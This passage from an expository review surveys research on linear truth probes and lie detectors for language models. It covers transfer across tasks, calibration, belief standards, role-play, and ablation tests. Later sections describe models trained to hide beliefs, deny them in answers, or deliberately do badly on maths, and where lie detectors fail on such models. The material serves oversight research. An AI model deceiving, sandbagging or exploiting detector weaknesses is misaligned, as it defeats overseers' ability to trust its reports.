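Researchers disagree about what these results imply about language models. If a model has one general truth direction, a probe that fails to transfer has missed it. If truth has a separate direction for each task, no single probe can work on every task without training data from each one.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for separate truth directions for different tasks. They trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether answers from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were correct, and compared every pair of probes. Probes for three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on one another's data. Those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine similarity between probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher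 similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

They also tried to improve the transfer. A probe trained on the other six datasets still did much worse than one trained on the target task. So did the best weighted combination of six separate probes, even though they chose the weights using labels from the target task. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them, did no better than a linear one trained on the same six datasets. On unseen tasks, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. The safest method of setting the cut-off lowered this to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of right answers.

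Armstrong and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which a direction from ARC-Challenge also worked on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA. In the Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the directions for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions were partially aligned.

The best evidence for a general truth direction is transfer without any training on the target task, as in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. That paper argues that the direction becomes more consistent as models become more capable. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it held even under negation on all six topics. Liu and colleagues also see their 70% on unseen tasks as a hopeful sign, and Mistral-7b reached 77%.

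In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both kinds of direction exist in the same model, along with others that cover some domains but not all. They wrote datasets for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and adapted one for ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four. The same probes failed on two datasets built around lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

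They separated the directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another, and so on. The first five directions worked across domains. After removing directions shared by all or several domains, they could still train probes that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems, because a probe can combine separate directions for each domain. Suppose truth in domain 1 appears only in the first component of the activations, as 1 or −1, and truth in domain 2 only in the second. A probe with weights (1, 1) then classifies statements in both domains perfectly, although the domains share no truth direction. In a third domain that uses a third component, this probe gives every statement the same score. Ying and colleagues suggest that their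 general directions may be sums of specific ones. In steering experiments on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, adding domain-specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers on average, while adding a general direction slightly reduced it.

A fairer test leaves a whole domain out of training. By this test, the general direction is real but incomplete, since probes on LLaMA2-7b-chat reached about 70% accuracy on unseen tasks and 79% when training included data from the test dataset. Transfer among the five kinds of truth is stronger evidence than joint training, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. Gemini-3-Pro wrote four of the five datasets, so a probe could have learned patterns specific to Gemini-3-Pro's false statements. But the ethical data came from elsewhere, and transfer worked there too.

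Differences in labelling also explain some of the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues labelled a model's own answers as right or wrong, while the studies that found the broadest transfer mostly trained on statements given to the model. The signs of an arithmetic slip may have little in common with the signs of failing to recall a name, even if the model represents the truth of plain statements similarly across topics. A mixture of general and specific directions fits the evidence best, but nobody has yet shown how much of the general part reflects truth rather than a correlate such as popularity.

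### What a low cosine similarity means

Much of the evidence for separate directions comes from cosine similarities between probes, which are easy to misread. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly orthogonal, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 suggests that two probes share something. Azizian and colleagues nevertheless call probes with similarities below 0.5 nearly orthogonal.

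Two probes can also share a truth feature and still look unrelated. In the worked example, the probe had weights of 2.94 on belief and 1.39 on truth. Suppose a second probe is trained on misconceptions, where belief agrees with truth only 20% of the time. Its weights are −1.39 on belief and 1.39 on truth. The two probes weight truth equally, but their cosine similarity is −0.34.

A further problem is that activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while cosine similarity counts every component equally. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

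$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the two components are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The second component varies too little to affect the scores much, so the two probes rank most statements alike.

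When Ying and colleagues tested probes across domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary similarity. The numerator of the weighted similarity is the covariance of the two probes' weighted sums on the test data, so the whole expression is their correlation. In a domain where the local probe is almost always right, another probe that agrees with it must do well too, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure is good for comparing directions, but it can't replace labelled data in the new domain, because one of the two probes has to be trained there.

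### What retraining can establish

If a probe's plot is flat on a new kind of statement, training another probe on that kind shows whether the old direction was the problem, as it was for the counting tasks. In the worked example, retraining on data where belief is unrelated to truth gives weights of 0 and 1.39, and AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.8. The activations are the same as before, so they already contained the information about truth. The old direction did worse on these statements because it relied mostly on belief.

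Retraining shows that the probe can find information about the labels, but that information may again be something other than truth. On XSum, a set of news summaries, Liu and colleagues found that logistic regression improved from 64% to 90% when they added the dataset's own training examples. The correct summaries came from the dataset, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the false ones, so the retrained probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. On TriviaQA, where the answers are too short to show much style, it improved only from 71% to 75%.

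If retraining fails, as it largely did on Servedio and colleagues' model-written answers, the old direction isn't the main problem.

### Separating truth from a suspected feature

Testing whether a probe relies on one particular feature takes statements in which that feature and truth are unrelated. For popular belief, this means equal numbers of four kinds of statement:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
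| Widely believed | Paris is in France | Humans use only 10% of their brains |
| Not widely believed | Reno is further west than Los Angeles | Lima is in Mongolia |

AUROC should then be computed separately for each row. A probe that responds only to belief gets 0.5 in both rows. The mixed probe from the worked example gets 0.8 in both, but only 0.65 on the pooled set. Scoring the rows separately can therefore reveal a truth signal that a spurious feature partly hides. With 100 statements of each kind, the margin on each row's AUROC is about ±0.08, small enough to tell these two probes apart.

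Another useful check is the AUROC with belief instead of truth as the label. Both example probes get 1.0, because they score every believed statement above every statement that isn't believed. A probe that responded only to truth would get about 0.5.

The plausible statements from Servedio and colleagues provide this kind of test for improbable wording, although the statements in each pair were matched only approximately. The same design works for sentence length, the fame of the subject, or whether a person or a model wrote the text. It can rule out only features that someone has thought to test, so it also helps to train on many unrelated datasets, where an unsuspected feature is unlikely to coincide with truth in all of them.

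## Does the check measure what is true or what the model believes?

Even a probe with no spurious features can give a flat plot. The labels record what is true, but the activations can only hold what the language model has worked out, which may be incomplete or wrong. The plot therefore depends on both whether the model's beliefs match the truth and whether the probe's predictions match those beliefs.

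In the simplest case, the model takes every statement to be either true or false and is right with probability $a$, and the probe reads the model's view correctly with probability $r$. If half the statements are true, and both kinds of error are independent and equally common for true and false statements, the correlation between the probe's verdict and the label is

$$(2a-1)(2r-1)$$

| Model right | Probe reads the model correctly | Correlation | Probe's verdict right |
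|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | −0.54 | 23% |

A correlation of zero shows that one of the two factors is zero, but not which one. The last row could describe a set of misconceptions that the model shares. There, the plot slopes down even though the probe almost perfectly tracks what the model believes.

The formula assumes that the probe's output depends on the truth only through what the model believes. A probe trained on labels can violate this assumption by combining features that predict truth, even if the model never combines them itself.

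### Four standards for belief

Saying that a model has a "view" needs some justification. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, whose earlier probes failed on negated statements, propose four standards for judging whether "belief" is a useful name for an internal representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

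The plot tests accuracy. Beliefs can help explain why language models perform so well only if many of them are true. But Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model should know the answer. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker has true beliefs about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. For the same reason, "humans have free will" and claims about string theory are no use for testing a probe, even if one wants to know what the model believes about them.

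Herrmann and Levinstein consider a weaker standard than accuracy, that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text. A model trained on bad text could meet this standard with mostly false beliefs, and a probe that read them correctly would give a flat or falling plot. They prefer accuracy for models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, because it is very hard to say which falsehoods such a model ought to believe. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially curated data.

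Coherence means the scores roughly obey logic and probability theory, and rewording a statement doesn't change its score. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover combinations of statements, such as two facts joined by "and". Uniformity means the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. If the truth direction stays on the same line but flips its sign from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different method. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since it is meant to let people read beliefs in areas where they don't know the answers, and a better theory of where models store truth could make it easier to meet.

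A model uses a representation if it draws on that representation when producing its output. The plot can't show whether this happens, because it compares only scores and labels.

The accuracy standard limits what a flat plot can show. A flat plot is evidence against the probe if we expect the model to have learned the answers, as with Marks and Tegmark's large cities. Otherwise, it may be the correct result.

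### Ignorance and the third category

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing a probe's calibration with statements that a model can't reasonably be sure about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." Because the model has no evidence either way, a good probe should give about 0.5 both to this statement and to the claim that the number is odd.

Nobody can label the star statement, so it can't appear on a reliability diagram. Fresh coin tosses are a practical substitute. A tester can toss a coin 1,000 times after the model's training has ended and write a statement for each toss, such as "Toss 37 landed heads", without giving the model the results. A good probe would score every statement at about 0.5, so its diagram would have a single point near (0.5, 0.5), like probe B's. If the scores were spread between 0.1 and 0.9, the plot would look like probe C's and would show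 that the probe reports confidence the model has no basis for.

Checking coherence alone wouldn't catch this fault. The number of stars is either even or odd, so the two scores should add up to 1. But scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet that requirement, and so do 0.5 and 0.5.

Some statements don't fit on the scale between false and true at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's invented cities are an example. There is a fact about the number of stars, even if nobody knows it, but there is no fact about where the city of Staakess lies. A probe with only two labels has to place both statements on the same line, and 0.5 is the natural place for each. With three probabilities that add up to 1, the difference is easy to express:

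| Statement | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They report that language models carry a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the signals for true and false are not always opposites, so a low score for "true" isn't always evidence that the model represents a statement as false.

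The third signal may partly reflect unfamiliar names rather than whether the statements have a truth value. Real but very obscure towns would make a good control, because their names are just as unfamiliar but statements about them are true or false. Treating statements about Staakess as neither true nor false is also a convention, and one could reasonably label them all false because no such city exists. For a test set with only two labels, leaving out statements about invented cities is safest.

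### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

To find out whether a flat plot comes from the probe or from the model's lack of knowledge, one can ask the model to judge each statement and compare three things: the label, the probe's verdict and the model's answer. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, and the probe is right on 500 of them. Three invented situations produce the same result for the probe but different tables:

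| Situation | Both right | Only probe right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the facts, probe fails | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Model is wrong half the time, probe follows it | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Model guesses, probe is unrelated to its guesses | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In the first situation, the model answers 90% of the questions correctly, so it has the information and the probe has missed it. In the second, the probe agrees with the model's answer 90% of the time, including on 450 statements where both are wrong. The probe may be reading the model's view correctly, but a feature that influences both the probe and the answer, such as how familiar a statement sounds, would produce the same table. In the third, the model's answers show no knowledge for the probe to find, so there is little reason to blame the probe.

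Results for true and false statements should go in separate tables. A model that answers "true" to everything is right half the time, as is a model that guesses, so a pooled table can make the two look the same.

In the second situation, the model may be ignorant or may hold false beliefs. Asking each question several times, in different words, helps to tell which. If the answer changes, the model probably doesn't know, whereas a false belief is more likely if it gives the same wrong answer every time. The scores may also differ, since ignorance should put them near 0.5, while a mixture of firm true and false beliefs should put each score near 0 or 1.

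The model's answers are not a perfect record of its beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that everything in a prompt can affect the answer, so no prompt is guaranteed to bring out what a model "really" thinks. A model may also answer falsely on purpose. We would then see many statements on which the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, both with high confidence. Liu and colleagues called this pattern deception.

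### Calibration and credence

A credence is a degree of belief. If a model has credences, a probe can be perfectly calibrated and still report them wrongly.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of 500 statements, of which 90% are true, and a credence of 0.3 in another 500, of which 10% are true. The model is underconfident. Its activations distinguish the two groups, and logistic regression learns how often the statements in each group are true:

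| | First group | Second group | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's credence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score of a probe trained on labels | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The trained probe is probe A, with an ECE of 0. A probe that reported the model's credences exactly would have an ECE of 0.2, and recalibrating it would make it a less accurate measure of those credences. A trained probe's probabilities can differ from the model's credences because, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain, training penalises the probe for the probabilities it reports but never penalises the language model. The low ECEs of working probes are therefore evidence that their scores match the labels, but weak evidence about how confident the model is.

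Economists can measure people's credences by offering them bets, or by paying them according to the Brier score of their forecasts, which rewards honest reports. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

Coherence offers a partial check on the scale of a probe's scores. A statement and its negation aren't enough, because their scores can add up to 1 even if the scale is wrong. Three options are more informative. Suppose the model's credences that a painting is by Monet, Manet or Degas are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and it rules out everyone else. A probe that doubles the log-odds would report 0.69, 0.06 and 0.06, which add up to only 0.81, so the scores can't all be coherent credences. A sum of 1 wouldn't prove that the scores are the model's own credences, since a probe could find coherent numbers for some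 other quantity.

The contrast-consistent method of Burns and colleagues uses no labels, so it might seem better suited to reading credences. For a statement with score $p^+$ and its negation with score $p^-$, it minimises the average of

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Some example scores give these losses:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
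| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the model's credence in a statement is 0.6, the correct scores for the statement and its negation are 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is far lower at 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards those values whatever the model's credence is. Even the incoherent pair of 0.9 and 0.3 has a lower loss than the correct pair. The Brier score, where lower is also better, favours the correct score. Calculated with the model's credence, the expected Brier score is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.39 for reporting 0.99.

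The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a contrast-consistent probe can at best recover yes-or-no beliefs. In their tests on LLaMA-30b, it didn't recover those either. Linear probes reached losses between 0.002 and 0.004, close to the minimum, but were only 53% to 56% accurate.

### Whose beliefs does a probe read?

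A language model can play a flat-earther, so a probe might follow either the character's beliefs or the model's usual view. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models to test which it follows. For each question, one response came from the model as a helpful assistant and the other from the same model playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist, a *Star Trek* citizen and a medieval physician.

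The researchers define the model's default belief as what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded any question on which the assistant contradicted the facts, so default belief and truth coincide throughout the dataset. The dataset can therefore show whether a probe follows the character or the assistant, but not whether it follows the assistant or the truth.

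Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work. Some score truth and others score lying or deception, but every AUROC here measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones. On Llama, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each response followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup every false response followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both responses under the character's prompt.

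They built three more tests in which truth conflicts with something else. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than a true one. In the persona test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer obeys an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

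These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements without a chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
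| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so under a character's prompt it usually ranked the character's falsehoods above the facts. The persona test is evidence against the idea that the probe reads the character's beliefs. The probe's low score on compliance suggests that it responds to whether an answer follows instructions, and a true answer from a flat-earther does not. But this can't fully explain the reversal, because on Gemma 4 31B the same kind of probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still got only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

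The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three extra tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from these features. Its score of 0.98 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contain no characters. This score suggests that a probe can detect the assistant's default view even when the model is playing a role, if the probe's training separates truth from obedience.

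In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black asked whether playing a role changes a model's internal representation of truth. For 15 historical characters, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

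Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the probe score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model also gave up these beliefs easily. When Sturgeon and colleagues wrote one into its reply and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would have accepted. The model tended to defend claims with higher probe scores more often, defending about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

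Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of harmful examples, had a larger effect. Training on bad medical advice raised the probe scores of falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false claims. A heavier form of character training had an intermediate effect on probe scores, but those models defended their false claims about as often.

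For the forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models said that between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3–6% without the role. The probe readings also moved towards "true".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that, under a character's prompt, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than matched falsehoods, for all 15 characters. They consider the shift small because the scores stayed closer to those of false statements than to those of true ones. How far a role moves the readings is still disputed, and may depend on the probe, the layer and the wording of the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on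 plain text, and in Llama's chat format it worked well at layer 56 but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

### Models with known hidden beliefs

Role-play is a poor test of lying because nobody knows whether the model temporarily believes what its character believes. Fine-tuning has the same problem. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to say the words as a reflex. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

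They then trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each one acts on a hidden belief or aim, mentions it in the reasoning it writes before answering, and denies it in the answer. One kind assumes every user is female. It uses the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but it answers that it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

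Cooney and colleagues checked that such beliefs went beyond the training examples by using new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Models trained to do badly on English maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new ones. A model can often give a suitable answer without drawing on the belief, so a score below 100% doesn't show that the model lacks it.

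These models separate belief from truth more sharply than the role-play data do. The prompts don't reveal the user's gender, so there is no actual truth to check a probe's score against, only the belief that training was meant to instil.

Cooney and colleagues tested several lie detectors on the new models and on ordinary models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gets 0.5. The table gives medians:

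| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. Much of its failure therefore probably comes from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

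They also gave the original models the gender instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The other two detectors did badly on the prompted models too, so this kind of lie was a problem for them even without fine-tuning.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the belief. They describe a circularity that is hard to avoid, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set of verified lies will therefore leave out lies that nobody can verify, and detectors may do worse on those.

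### Does the model use what the probe reads?

All of these tests compare a probe's score with something else, so they can't show whether the score reflects anything the model relies on. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard requires an experiment on the model itself. One common method removes the probe's direction from each activation and then checks whether the model behaves differently:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

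In the toy example with weights (1, 0.4), the centred activation for "Paris is in France" was (2, 0), which scores 2. Removing the probe's direction changes the activation to (0.28, −0.69), which scores 0. Every other statement also scores 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the model still classifies the statements just as well, its answers didn't depend on that direction at that layer and token.

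Ghosh applied this to answers given in the role of a scholar from 1500. Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by between 0% and 13%. For example, if the role had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% smaller effect would still leave that share at about 57%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model writes its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict a model's answers very well without measuring what produces them.

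Ghosh is fairly confident of this result across the four model families but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model may hold the same information along other directions. Roger's 20 successive probes were at right angles to each other and nearly as accurate as the first, which shows how much information can remain after one direction is removed. A later layer could also recompute the answer from tokens that the experiment did not change.

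This result and Marks and Tegmark's could both hold, although they seem to clash. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, adding a truth direction made LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements much like true ones, which shows that the model can respond to the direction but not that it normally does. Ghosh also asked the narrower question of whether a role changes the answers through the truth direction. A model could use that direction for ordinary questions and bypass it when playing a character.

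If the model's answers change when the probe's direction is removed, that result needs a control too, because removing any large part of an activation may disrupt the model. Removing a random direction is a weak control, since a random direction usually carries very little of the variation in the activations. It is fairer to compare with removing a direction that is unrelated to truth but carries about as much variation as the probe's.

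Most such experiments ask the model whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to see effects on other tasks. In their example, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella, the model is using the representation as a belief. They admit that the right outcome on these tasks is often harder to predict, because an honest model and a deceptive one can use the same belief to produce opposite answers.

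This kind of experiment can also help explain a flat plot. Suppose a probe's outputs match the model's answers on most statements, but both are wrong half the time. Suppose also that pushing activations along the probe's direction reverses the model's answers and changes related decisions as a change of belief would. Then the probe is probably measuring the model's beliefs correctly, and the plot is flat because those beliefs are wrong as often as they are right.
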